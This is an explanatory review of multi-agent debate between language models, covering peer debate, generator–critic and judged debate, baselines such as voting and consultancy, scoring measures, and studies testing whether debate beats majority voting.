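# When debate between AI models gives better answers than a single model

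## What debate between models is and how its benefit is measured

In debate between AI models, or multi-agent debate, two or more large language models (LLMs), or several copies of one model, exchange arguments about an answer before anyone accepts it. Researchers use debate to get more accurate answers from existing models and to help a person or a weaker model supervise a stronger one. The resulting answer is sometimes more accurate than a single model's and sometimes less. Explanations of the difference fall roughly into four groups: the models correct each other by argument; the gain comes from sampling several answers and voting; debate helps when it changes more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong; or debate helps by bringing useful information to a judge's attention.

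*When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It* (Parmar, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes a data-cleaning experiment at Meta. One model, the *generator*, receives tables of US government data with deliberately inserted errors, such as typos, missing values and inconsistent formats, and lists the cells that seem faulty. A second model, the *critic*, is instructed to find mistakes. It checks each item on the list against the table and returns a verdict with its evidence. The generator then revises the list, and the exchange can run for up to three rounds. For example, the list might include a four-digit postcode in a column of five-digit ones, and a surname with an unusual spelling. The critic can confirm the postcode error by looking down the column, but it may find no evidence in the table that the surname is wrong and object to its inclusion.

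### Three forms of debate

Procedures called debate differ most in who makes the final decision. In *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) surveyed 141 studies and found no widely accepted definition of debate. The group made the decision in 52.3% of the 151 set-ups in those studies, and a judge made it in 39.1%. Another 4.0% combined the two, usually by having a judge decide when the group could not agree.

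In *peer debate*, every model has the same job. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard version. Several copies of a model answer a question independently. Each copy then reads the others' answers and reasoning and is asked to update its own response, and this step repeats. In one example, two copies count the gems in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy sets the problem up wrongly and answers 225. The other finds 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, which gives the correct total of 595. After reading that solution, the first copy corrects the number of rubies but miscounts the emeralds and answers 560. It reaches 595 after another exchange.

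Peers do not always converge, so the procedure needs a rule for choosing the final answer, most often a majority vote. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, write the rule as y_T = V(y_1,T, …, y_N,T), where N is the number of models, T is the number of debate rounds, y_i,T is the answer of model i after the last round, and V is the function that picks the most frequent answer. When T = 0, the models vote on their initial answers without debating. Plain voting is therefore a special case of peer debate, which matters when judging what debate has added.

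The table-cleaning case belongs to the *generator–critic* form, which has neither a vote nor a judge. The generator's last revision is the final answer. The critic can only object, and its influence depends on the generator's *compliance rate*, the share of objections that the generator accepts. A generator that accepts every objection effectively lets the critic control the answer. This form is a borderline case of debate under some researchers' definitions. Motger and colleagues, for example, exclude one-way feedback and require that the models be able to present opposing arguments over several rounds.

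*Debate before a judge* is the oldest of the three. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, described it as a game with five steps:

1. Two models receive a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which model wins.
5. The game is zero-sum, so each model tries to maximize its own chance of winning.

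"AI safety via debate" illustrates the method with the choice of a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might reasonably change sides after each statement. The hope is that two strong opponents will raise the considerations that matter, so that the judge doesn't have to think of them alone. This depends on the empirical claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

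Irving and colleagues intended debate as a way to *train* models. After training, a model can answer without debating. Most later experiments run debates between existing models and test whether the judge picks the right answer. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), the question is about a science-fiction story that only the debaters can read. One debater must defend the correct answer and the other a wrong one. In each of three rounds, they write their arguments simultaneously, and a tool marks which quotations occur in the story. The judge, a person or a model, then reads the transcript and chooses the final answer.

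Debates differ in purpose as well as procedure. Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* contrasts models that try to agree on an answer with models that try to convince a judge. Models trying to agree may all change their answers, and agreement counts as success. A debater assigned an answer keeps defending it even when the opponent is right, so the judge has to allow for that possibility.

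### What debate competes with

The most obvious comparison is with one answer from one model. This is useful to someone deciding whether to use debate in a working system, but if debate does better, the comparison doesn't show why. Debate produces more candidate answers, gives the models a second look at the problem and uses far more computation, and any of these could explain the improvement. In the table-cleaning experiment, debate used about 28,600 tokens (words or fragments of words) per table, against about 4,500 for a single model.

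*Self-consistency* uses several answers, as debate does, but involves no exchange of arguments. One model answers the same question several times independently, and the most frequent answer becomes the final one. Suppose that a single answer is right 70% of the time, and that debate and self-consistency are both right 80% of the time. Debate then beats a single answer by ten percentage points but does no better than self-consistency. Only the comparison with self-consistency helps show whether the exchange of arguments improved the answers.

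The comparison also depends on how many answers each method generates. Three models that answer once and then revise twice generate nine answers. Comparing the debate's result with a vote over the three initial answers shows what the two rounds of revision added, but the debate used three times as many answers as the vote. In a *budget-matched comparison*, the vote is taken over nine answers, or over as many as fit into the same number of tokens. Matching on total tokens can give the vote more than nine answers, because debaters also use tokens to read one another's arguments.

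Another control has a model check its own work, so the answer still gets a second look but there is no second participant. Du and colleagues included a version in which the model reflects on its first response. Parmar and colleagues also gave a lone generator the same code-running tool that one of their critics had, so that the tool could not account for any difference between the two conditions. A critic can be another copy of the generator's model, in which case it differs from a self-checking model only in having a fresh conversation and different instructions.

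When models debate before a judge, the benefit is measured by how often the judge is right, so this kind of debate needs its own baselines. A natural first baseline is the judge answering alone. Khan and colleagues used a *naive* judge, who sees only the question and the possible answers, and an *expert* judge, who also has the story. If judges who see a debate are right more often than the naive judge, the debate gave them useful information, though many other procedures would probably also help if they supplied quotations from a text the judge had never seen. The expert judge's accuracy gives a rough ceiling.

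The other usual baseline is *consultancy*, which *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) introduced. A single model argues for one answer and the judge asks it questions, but no opponent replies. Khan and colleagues kept the amount of reading equal by capping both kinds of transcript at 900 words, with three 300-word arguments from a consultant or six 150-word arguments split between two debaters.

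In standard consultancy, the experimenter assigns the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would score 50%, however good the model. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) suggest in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that this makes consultancy a weak baseline. They also test *open consultancy*, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend. If it chooses correctly 80% of the time, a judge who always believes it will score 80%. The same debates could therefore easily beat standard consultancy but lose to open consultancy.

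Consultancy is still a useful baseline because it resembles ordinary use. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that a person who questions one model about its answer is in the position of a consultancy judge. Open consultancy seems the closer match, since users don't normally assign a chatbot a random answer to defend. In *double consultancy*, the judge gets a separate case for each answer, but neither advocate can respond to the other. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites a comparison in which double consultancy was the strongest baseline. It is hard for debate to beat because it already presents both sides, so debate adds only the rebuttals.

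### Detection and generation tasks

In a *detection task*, a model judges whether each given item is wrong, yes or no. Examples are finding the faulty cells in a table and spotting phishing emails. In a *generation task*, a model produces new content, such as the value that belongs in an empty cell, or a sequence of cleaning steps that splits a column of full names, removes duplicate records and puts all dates into one format.

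The difference affects what a correction involves. If a critic shows that a cell on the list is fine, the generator deletes it from the list, which fixes the error. If a critic shows that a proposed value for an empty cell is wrong, the generator still has to find the right one, and its next attempt may be no better. The steps of a cleaning sequence can also depend on one another, so a bad change to an early step may spoil later ones.

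A critic can still check the output of some generation tasks. Repairing faulty cells in a table counts as generation because it means writing new values, but a critic can often check each repair separately against the rest of the table. Checking whole sequences of steps tends to be harder.

### Scoring the answers

When each question has one right answer, *accuracy*, the share of questions answered correctly, is a sufficient measure. In debate before a judge, this means the judge's accuracy. Khan and colleagues make the consultancy score comparable with debate by averaging it over runs where the model is assigned the right answer and runs where it is assigned the wrong one.

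Accuracy works badly for lists of errors. Take a table of 900 cells, of which 20 are faulty. A model that returns an empty list has classified 880 cells correctly, an accuracy of 98%, and has found nothing. Researchers therefore use three other measures:

- *Precision* is the share of listed cells that really are faulty.
- *Recall* is the share of faulty cells that appear on the list.
- *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

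If the model lists 25 cells and 15 of them are faulty, precision is 15/25, or 60%, and recall is 15/20, or 75%. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is about 0.67. F1 is low when either precision or recall is low. A model that listed all 900 cells would have perfect recall, but a precision of about 2% and an F1 of about 0.04.

*Macro-F1* is the plain average of the F1 scores for each category, here "faulty" and "sound", so the rare category counts as much as the common one. In the table-cleaning experiment, Parmar and colleagues compare F1 averaged over many tables, which is a different measure.

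Generation tasks often call for other scores. For cleaning sequences, the same researchers measure the share of steps that refer to existing columns and the share of cells that match a clean version of the table after a program runs the steps. A sequence can score perfectly on the first measure and still clean the table badly, because that measure only detects invented columns.

*Cohen's d* expresses differences measured on different scales in a common unit. It is the difference between two average scores divided by their pooled standard deviation, a combined measure of how much scores vary within each condition. If debate raises average F1 from 0.30 to 0.45 and the pooled standard deviation is 0.30, then d = 0.15/0.30 = 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The same rise with a standard deviation of 0.15 would give d = 1.0, so a large d does not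 always mean a large gain in percentage points. When both conditions use the same tables, researchers more often divide by the standard deviation of the table-by-table differences. Parmar and colleagues report the pooled version so that their results can be compared with other studies, and in their data the two versions differ by at most 0.12.

### Scoring the critic

A critic's task is to detect which of the generator's answers are wrong. Suppose a generator answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. Its *baseline accuracy*, p_g, is 60%, and the remaining 40% is the *headroom*, the most that debate could add. A critic then examines all 100 answers.

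| | Critic flags as wrong | Critic approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| Right answers | 18 | 42 | 60 |
| Total | 46 | 54 | 100 |

The *error-detection rate*, s, is the critic's recall on errors, or the share of wrong answers that it flags. Here it is 28/40, or 70%. The *false-alarm rate*, f, is the share of right answers that the critic flags, here 18/60, or 30%. The critic's overall accuracy, or *verification accuracy*, p_c, is the share of all answers that it judges correctly. It flags 28 wrong answers and approves 42 right ones, so p_c is 70/100, or 70%. In general, p_c = (1 − p_g) × s + p_g × (1 − f).

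The flags have lower precision, since only 28 of the 46 objections (about 61%) are justified. F1 is 0.65 for the wrong answers and 0.74 for the right ones, so macro-F1 is about 0.69.

Verification accuracy can mislead on its own. A critic that flagged far fewer answers, ten of the wrong ones and none of the right ones, would judge 10 + 60 = 70 answers correctly and also score 70%. Its error-detection rate would be 25% and its false-alarm rate zero. A critic that approved everything would score 60% without detecting any errors.

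## The view that models correct each other by exchanging arguments

Peer debate might improve answers because models notice each other's mistakes. Copies of one model often answer the same question differently, since each response involves some randomness, and they go wrong in different places. A copy that reads two conflicting solutions can look for the step where they diverge, reject the faulty reasoning and keep the sound parts of each. A vote can't do this because it uses only the final answers. If most copies misread a question in the same way, more samples will mostly repeat the misreading, whereas one copy with a good argument might persuade the rest.

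On this view, debating an opponent should also help a model more than rechecking its own answer. *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (2023) describes "Degeneration-of-Thought", in which a model that is confident in an answer produces no new ideas when it reflects on it, even if the answer is wrong. The paper proposes having models argue "tit for tat" before a judge, so that objections come from another model. The method worked well only when the disagreement was modest and the stopping point was flexible.

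### The 2023 experiments

Du and colleagues mostly used three copies of gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, an early ChatGPT model, with two rounds of debate. For a maths problem, they first prompted each copy to explain its reasoning and finish with a single number. A program then pasted the other copies' full responses into each copy's conversation. Each copy had to check those solutions and rewrite its own in the same step, without being told which was right.

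The reasoning tests consisted of 100 arithmetic expressions with six numbers each, 100 grade-school word problems from the GSM8K benchmark, and 300 chess positions for which the model had to suggest the next move. The chess program Stockfish scored the moves.

| Method | Arithmetic | GSM8K | Chess score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 67.0% | 77.0% | 91.4 |
| Single model with reflection | 72.1% | 75.0% | 102.1 |
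| Majority vote | 69.0% | 81.0% | 102.2 |
| Debate | 81.8% | 85.0% | 122.9 |

Debate scored highest on all three tasks, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others. On GSM8K it beat the vote by four problems out of 100, which is about the standard error on each score. Its lead of almost 13 points on arithmetic is less likely to be due to chance. In both comparisons, the debaters generated at least six answers while the vote used three, so a larger vote might have closed some of the gap.

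Du and colleagues also found gains on factual tasks. On 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, accuracy rose from 63.9% for a single answer to 71.1% with debate. They left out the majority vote here, explaining that individual responses are hard to compare. That is true of biographies, another of their tasks, but multiple-choice answers are easy to count. Reflection lowered the MMLU score to 57.7%, which is consistent with the idea that a model struggles to correct itself alone.

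Debate can produce a correct answer even when every participant starts out wrong, and this is the most striking evidence for the view. In one problem, Carla is downloading a 200 GB file at 2 GB a minute. At 40%, a restart interrupts her for 20 minutes, and she then has to begin the download again. ChatGPT answered 120 minutes because it counted only the remaining 120 GB after the restart. Google's Bard answered 100 minutes, but mentioned in its working that the whole file takes 100 minutes to download. After reading this, ChatGPT added 40 minutes before the restart, 20 minutes for the restart and 100 minutes for the full download. This gave the correct total of 160, which a vote between 120 and 100 could not have produced. Of the 20 problems in the set, Bard alone solved 11, ChatGPT alone solved 14, and the two in debate solved 17.

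Du and colleagues give examples of such recoveries but don't say how common they are. They also saw debates converge on a wrong answer, which the models then confidently affirmed. The copies were rather agreeable, and prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers. This would be expected if the benefit came from examining arguments, because a copy that gives in immediately hasn't examined any. On arithmetic, accuracy improved with extra rounds up to about the fourth, then levelled off.

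### Teams of different models

If debate works because participants make different mistakes, a group of different models should do better than copies of one model. *ReConcile* (2023) tested this by having ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2 discuss each question and estimate their confidence in their answers. Across seven benchmarks of commonsense, mathematical and logical reasoning, the group did better than self-consistency and earlier forms of debate built on the same models. Using different models produced the largest gains, and their responses also varied more by a measure of textual similarity.

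Each participant in ReConcile also improved individually, which voting can't achieve because it doesn't change the individual answers. But a weaker model can improve by copying a stronger one without following its argument, and a mixed team also brings in knowledge that some of its members lack. The results are clearer evidence that mixing different models helps than that exchanging arguments does.

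### Debate as inference about a hidden concept

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, offer a mathematical version of the view. They suppose that a hidden *concept*, or interpretation of the task, guides each response. In the download problem, one concept is that Carla starts again from zero, and another is that she resumes where she stopped. A debater doesn't know which concept is true, but treats everyone's responses as evidence and updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

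P(θ | x, Z) ∝ P(θ) × P(x | θ) × P(z₁ | θ) × … × P(zₙ | θ)

Here θ is a concept, x is the question, z₁ to zₙ are the responses from the last round, and Z is all of them together. P(θ) is the probability the debater assigns to the concept before it receives the question. A response that fits the true concept well raises the probability the debater assigns to that concept, which makes a right answer in the next round more likely.

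The theory makes these main assumptions:

- The true concept makes a correct answer more likely than any other concept does.
- The question is more likely to arise under the true concept than under any other.
- Every debater gives every concept some initial probability.
- Once the concept is fixed, the responses are independent of one another, and the earlier discussion has no further influence on them.
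- At least one initial response fits the true concept better than it fits any other. This response is the *seed*.

Hu and colleagues prove from these assumptions that the final answer of a debate is more likely to be right than a majority vote over the initial answers.

In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) identify the seed as a central sufficient condition. A seed is a response whose reasoning points more strongly to the truth than to any alternative, even if its final answer is wrong. Bard's remark about the full download could count as one, so the theory can account for cases where models recover after all giving wrong answers.

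But the other responses can outweigh a seed. Suppose a debater considers two concepts equally likely before reading three responses. One response, the seed, is three times as likely under the true concept, and each of the other two is three times as likely under the false one. The odds on the true concept become 3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/3, so the debater's belief in it falls from 50% to 25%. Without the seed, it would have fallen to 10%. Hu and colleagues prove that a round with a seed leads to better answers than a round without one, but it doesn't follow that accuracy rises in every round, as their main theorem requires.

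The comparison with voting has another weak step, because the proof treats the accuracy of the initial vote as roughly the average accuracy of the individual models, plus an error that it calls negligible for large groups. A vote can be much more accurate than its average voter. If seven independent models are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right about 87% of the time, and the gap grows with more such models. Showing that debate raises the average above 70% therefore wouldn't show that it beats the vote. The theorem seems better read as an account of how debate *could* help than as a guarantee that it will.

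Independence is also doubtful for copies of one model, which share training and so share many misconceptions. A debater that reads the same mistake three times may treat it as three separate pieces of evidence. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption may fail when models copy one another or have strong common biases. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) uses the same hidden-concept picture to explain why diverse responses can strengthen a correct hypothesis while correlated ones can entrench a shared error.

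Choi and colleagues reach a less hopeful result. In their theoretical model, debaters only count each other's answers, so expected accuracy stays the same between rounds. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds a private critique, in which each debater assesses what it has read before answering. If these critiques favour the right answer on average, accuracy rises. The disagreement between the theories is therefore about whether models can tell a good argument from a bad one, and *Learning from Self-Debate* proposes training them to do so.

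Yoa and colleagues instead try to restrict debate to questions where a seed is likely to matter. A leading model answers alone and consults others only when its word probabilities suggest that it is uncertain. They show that the gain over the leader alone is at least the product of the share of questions on which the leader is uncertain, the chance that another model supplies a seed, and the improvement a seed brings. If these are 30%, 50% and 20 percentage points, the gain is at least 3 points. This assumes that consulting others does no harm when there is no seed. The debates that converged on wrong answers give some reason to doubt that assumption.

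Hu and colleagues' own experiments had mixed results. They compared debate among seven copies of a model, lasting up to ten rounds, with a single vote among seven copies, so debate could use up to eleven times as many answers. Debate scored higher than voting in 15 of 22 combinations of model and benchmark, tied in one and scored lower in six. It raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score from 77.75% to 81.83% on LLMBar, which tests whether a model can pick the response that better follows an instruction. On questions asking whether statements about sports are plausible, Llama 3.1 8B scored 81.80% with voting but 74.00% with debate, which was below even its single-answer score of 78.67%. Debate amplified errors as well as correct answers. On another benchmark, the copies in most groups were either all right or all wrong within two rounds.

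### Recent results with closer budgets

Wrong answers can mislead the debaters that read them. *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking* (Tian, Feng and colleagues, 2026) represents a debater's chance of answering correctly as e^(−αN), where N is the number of wrong answers in the previous round and α measures how easily they mislead the debater. With α = 0.35, the chance is 100% after no wrong answers, about 70% after one and 50% after two. The formula overstates the chance when there are no wrong answers, but it gives a clear reason to remove bad answers before any debater reads them.

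Their method, *memory masking*, does this in two ways. In one version, the model labels each earlier solution as right, wrong or unsure, and the next round leaves out the rejected ones. The other version keeps only the solution with the lowest *perplexity*, meaning the one whose wording the model found least surprising. Tian and colleagues compared three debaters over two rounds with a vote over six answers, so the methods were matched in the number of answers. These are the accuracies on GSM8K, averaged over five runs of 100 questions each:

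| Model | Vote over six answers | Plain debate | Masking by labels | Masking by perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 83.6% | 91.8% | 89.0% | 89.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 96.4% | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.4% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 88.8% | 81.2% | 80.8% | 82.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 97.4% | 97.2% | 97.8% | 96.6% |

The first row is good evidence that models correct each other by exchanging arguments, although masking made the result slightly worse. But the vote in that row used only about half as many tokens as plain debate. With an equal token budget, it could have included nearly twelve answers.

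Voting did better than debate with the two models specialized in mathematics. On MATH, a harder benchmark, Qwen2.5-Math scored 82.0% with voting and 71.2% with plain debate. Perplexity masking raised the debate score to 80.2%, which suggests that bad material in the conversation caused much of the loss. Persuasion may not explain all of the loss. Tian and colleagues attribute this model's decline with more debaters to overlong outputs, which a model with a 4,096-token limit handles badly.

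*MADIAVE* (2025) also reports a gain from debate under a fixed number of model calls, on the task of inferring product attributes that a listing only implies. Two copies of GPT-4o debating for five rounds scored 87.91%, compared with 86.69% for a vote over ten answers and 85.68% for a single answer. Debate's lead over voting was larger for home products (85.78% to 83.15%). The comparison again matched the number of calls but not the number of tokens.

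*When Debate Helps* (2026) matches inference budgets for two small models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo3-7B. It finds gains over plain debate when the participants supply complementary candidate answers, and it treats checking those answers as part of how the debate reaches its result. This supports the idea that participants should make different mistakes. Because the comparison is with plain debate, the gain is weaker evidence about whether arguing beats voting.

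### What the view predicts

If arguments correct errors, answers should improve between rounds, and the majority answer should be right more often after the last round than after the first. Average accuracy can rise without the majority answer improving. If two of three models are right and the third adopts their answer, average accuracy rises from 67% to 100%, but the majority was already right. Argument improves on voting when a correct minority persuades a wrong majority, or when a group with no right answer finds one. These cases have to outnumber those in which a correct majority is talked out of its answer.

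On this view, better arguments should also produce more corrections. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), a study of logical puzzles, found that in one setting the teammates of a strong model, GPT-5 mini, corrected their answers less often (80% of the time) than the teammates of the weaker GPT-4.1 mini (93%). The paper attributes this to weaker models' inability to judge the quality of the reasoning they read. It also found that majority pressure suppresses independent correction, while models that began in a correct majority ended up right over 97% of the time.

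Kwak, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate and Visual Information Extraction for SeePhys Pro*, tested whether answers improved between rounds with much stronger models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). On 200 college-level physics questions in text form, choosing among the three models' answers raised accuracy from 72.0% for a single model to 79.5%. Further rounds added no net correct answers. This counts against the view, but their procedure accepted any initial majority and sent only the remaining disagreements to another round. When two models agreed, they were wrong about 17% of the time, and there was no further round in which the third model could have corrected them.

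## The view that the gain comes from sampling and voting

A debate produces several answers as well as arguments about them. On the sampling view, the extra answers account for nearly all of the improvement over a single model, so the models could skip the arguments and vote.

### Why voting raises accuracy

If three models each answer a yes-or-no question correctly with probability 0.6, independently of one another, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is right with probability 0.648, although no model has learned anything from the others. With nine such models, the probability is 0.733. Voting can also lower accuracy. If each model is right with probability 0.4, a majority of three is right with probability 0.352.

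When there are more than two possible answers, the right one only has to be the most common to win the vote. Choi and colleagues prove that the vote's accuracy approaches 100% as independent answers are added, provided that the right answer is likelier than any single wrong one. Their guarantees are weak for small groups, though. If each model is right more than half the time, the vote's accuracy is at least 1 − e^(−2N(p − ½)²), where N is the number of models and p is the accuracy of each. For three models that are each right 60% of the time, this guarantees an accuracy of only about 6%, while the actual accuracy is 64.8%.

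Correlated errors reduce the gain. Copies of one model tend to find the same questions hard. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on five-eighths of the questions and 10% of the time on the rest. Its average accuracy is still 60%, but a vote of three now scores only 61.8%, because it improves the answers to the easy questions and worsens the answers to the hard ones. *Learning from Self-Debate* expresses the loss as an effective number of voters:

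N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

If the correlation ρ between the models' answers is 0.25, nine answers are worth about three independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be worth only four. Debate can raise this correlation because models that have read the same transcript tend to answer alike.

### Why counting answers leaves the average belief unchanged

Choi and colleagues model debate as counting. Each debater has a weight for every possible answer and gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, the debater increases each answer's weight by the number of debaters, including itself, that gave that answer.

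Suppose three identical debaters start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on the wrong one. Each believes the right answer with probability 3/5 = 0.6, so each is right 60% of the time. After they read one another's answers, the total weight is 8, and there are four possible outcomes:

| Right answers among the three | Probability | New belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.216 | 6/8 = 0.750 |
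| 2 | 0.432 | 5/8 = 0.625 |
| 1 | 0.288 | 4/8 = 0.500 |
| 0 | 0.064 | 3/8 = 0.375 |

Multiplying each belief by its probability and adding the results gives 0.6, the belief they started with. The same holds for any starting weights. If the total weight is S and the belief is p, the weight on the right answer is pS. A debater that reads n answers expects np of them to be right, so its expected new belief is

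(pS + np) / (S + n) = p

This quantity is a *martingale*, which means its expected next value always equals its current value. Individual debates move towards the truth or away from it, but the movements cancel out on average.

The theorem's symmetry assumption is that each debater's belief equals the average belief of the debaters it reads, including itself. Identical copies that all read one another satisfy this assumption, but a mixed team generally doesn't. If three models hold beliefs of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, the expected accuracy of the strongest should fall and that of the other two should rise. Their average belief stays at 0.6 if they all read one another and start with the same total weight. A weak model can therefore improve in a debate even if the group as a whole does not.

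The theorem is about each debater's belief, so the accuracy of the final vote can still change. In the example above, a vote on the initial answers is right 64.8% of the time, but a vote after one exchange is right 64.2% of the time. The debaters have all updated on the same three answers, so they are more likely to be wrong together.

The more important limitation is that the debaters in this model never assess an argument. The model assumes that arguments make no difference, so it can't establish that this is true, and experiments are needed to find out.

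### How well real debates fit the theorem

Choi and colleagues tracked the average accuracy of five debaters over five rounds on seven benchmarks. They describe the results as essentially flat, which is fair for most of the benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy stayed at about 80% on medical exam questions but fell from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic and from 77.4% to 72.9% on GSM8K.

The measurements also seem to begin after the first exchange of answers, because the debaters' average on arithmetic starts at 54.0%, while a single copy of this model scored 81.4%. If so, the test missed the largest change, which was a drop in accuracy.

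The results of a more direct test fit the theorem better. The researchers ran the next round of a formal-logic debate five times from the same starting point and compared the average accuracy before and after. In six such comparisons, the two differed by at most 2.3 percentage points.

They also compared debate with a vote over the five initial answers. These are the average scores across the seven benchmarks:

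| Model | Single answer | Debate, 2 rounds | Debate, 5 rounds | Vote over 5 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0% | 73.8% | 70.5% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 69.3% | 67.6% | 72.4% |

The vote won with a third of the answers that the shorter debate used. But its lead in Qwen's average did not hold for every type of question. The vote won on arithmetic (99.0% to 76.0%) and, by less, on GSM8K, while the two-round debate tied or won on the other five benchmarks, by at most 2.7 points. With Llama, the vote won on five of the seven.

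The scoring method can change whether debate or voting scores higher. A program has to find the final answer in each response, and it sometimes misses a correct one. When Choi and colleagues extracted Qwen's GSM8K answers the way Du and colleagues had, debate scored 75.3% and voting 67.0%. When they told the models to give their answers in a fixed format, voting scored 94.0% and debate 88.7%. Some of debate's early lead over voting may therefore have come from answers the program missed.

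### Earlier doubts

Choi and colleagues recount earlier research that questioned debate's advantage. Huang, Chen and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2024) that models were too poor at correcting themselves for debate to succeed. Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues found in *Should We Be Going MAD?* (2024) that debate did no better than advanced single-model methods and was sensitive to its settings. Qineng Wang and colleagues (2024) found that one model with a good prompt could sometimes beat a group discussion.

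Hangfan Zhang and colleagues (2025) also found that debate had no consistent advantage over single-model methods. The title of their paper urges researchers to stop overvaluing debate and "embrace model heterogeneity", that is, to build teams from different models. Using different models was the most promising explanation of when debate might still help, but it needed to be tested against a vote among the same mixture of models.

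### A test on 23 models

In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) ran that comparison as part of a much larger study of whether variety among debaters causes the gains. They tested 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 0.6 billion to 109 billion parameters, in more than 5,500 debate and control runs.

In the basic debate, three copies of a model each answered and then revised their answers twice, which made nine answers. The control was a vote over nine independent answers from the same model. Both used the same spread of *temperatures*, which control how random a model's output is. Four of the five tasks had 100 questions each: arithmetic, GSM8K, MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. In the fifth, the models wrote biographies of 40 computer scientists, and other models checked the claims against reference articles. In a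 further condition, each debater adopted a different persona.

| Task | Single answer | Nine samples | Debate | Debate with personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 90.6% | 91.5% | 90.0% |
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.0% | 91.2% | 88.5% |
| MMLU | 69.9% | 76.8% | 76.5% | 75.2% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 80.6% | 78.3% | 73.9% |
| Biographies (precision of claims) | 54.6% | 64.6% | 55.6% | 51.8% |

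Debate clearly beat a single answer on GSM8K, MMLU and CommonsenseQA. Against a vote among nine samples, it tied on the first two and lost on CommonsenseQA by 2.3 points. The biography result is harder to interpret because there was no vote. Instead, the researchers pooled claims from nine independent biographies in the control but only three in the debate.

Comparing the methods at the same number of answers favored debate. The two methods generated about the same number of tokens, but debate used 3.4 times as many input and output tokens combined and took 1.6 times as long.

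At least one model, Mistral 7B, appears to be an exception to the averages. It scored 55% on GSM8K with debate and 40% with voting over nine samples. On GSM-Symbolic, which rewords the same kind of problem, it scored 52% with debate and 29% with voting. An advantage that large on two sets of problems is unlikely to be chance. But it didn't extend to the model's other tasks, and Llama 3.2 3B did better with voting on both sets.

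#### Errors repaired in debate

The debates did correct mistakes. Groups of identical models overturned 42.9% of the wrong majorities in their initial answers, and mixed groups overturned 63.7%. Individual debaters changed from wrong to right in 7.6% of cases and from right to wrong in 4.0%, so their average accuracy rose. The martingale theorem predicts no such rise for identical copies that only count answers.

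This is evidence that models can learn from each other's answers, but it doesn't show that debate is better than voting. Six of the debaters' nine answers were revisions, and using those six for fresh attempts instead improved the result by about as much.

#### Teams of different models

For the mixed-team test, Ferreira and colleagues formed 80 teams of three different models. Each team debated for three rounds, and the control was a vote over three independent answers from each member. Debate scored 88.4% and the vote 89.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.5 to 1.6 points for the gap. In a repeat with different questions, the vote led by 0.9 points.

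Teams of three strong models were an exception, with debate ahead by 0.4 points. In larger teams, with four different models and a duplicate of one, debate and voting were about equal overall. When the duplicated model was the weakest, debate won by 2.8 points on MMLU. This was debate's only significant win on a single task in the mixed-team comparisons, and with so many comparisons it may be due to chance.

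Mixing models did help. In 19 cases on the knowledge tasks, a debating team of weak or middling models beat its best member by at least ten points. In those cases, the average improvement was 13.5 points with debate and 16.4 with voting. The results support Hangfan Zhang and colleagues' argument for mixing models, but because voting gained more than debate, the benefit seems to come from pooling different answers.

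Artificial variety was less useful. Using a range of temperatures made no detectable difference to voting. Personas lowered accuracy, and a team of three near-identical personas did worst, scoring 7.3 points lower on CommonsenseQA than ordinary debate. More varied personas lost less, so the drop seems to come from playing a role at all.

#### The error that distorted the comparison

Debate initially scored 1.84 points lower than sampling, but much of that gap came from a technical fault. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, its *context window*, and a debate transcript grows with every round. Five models that write out long chains of reasoning ran out of room and returned empty final answers, which the scoring program marked wrong. In some debates among seven copies of Qwen3.5-27B, over 90% of the final answers were empty.

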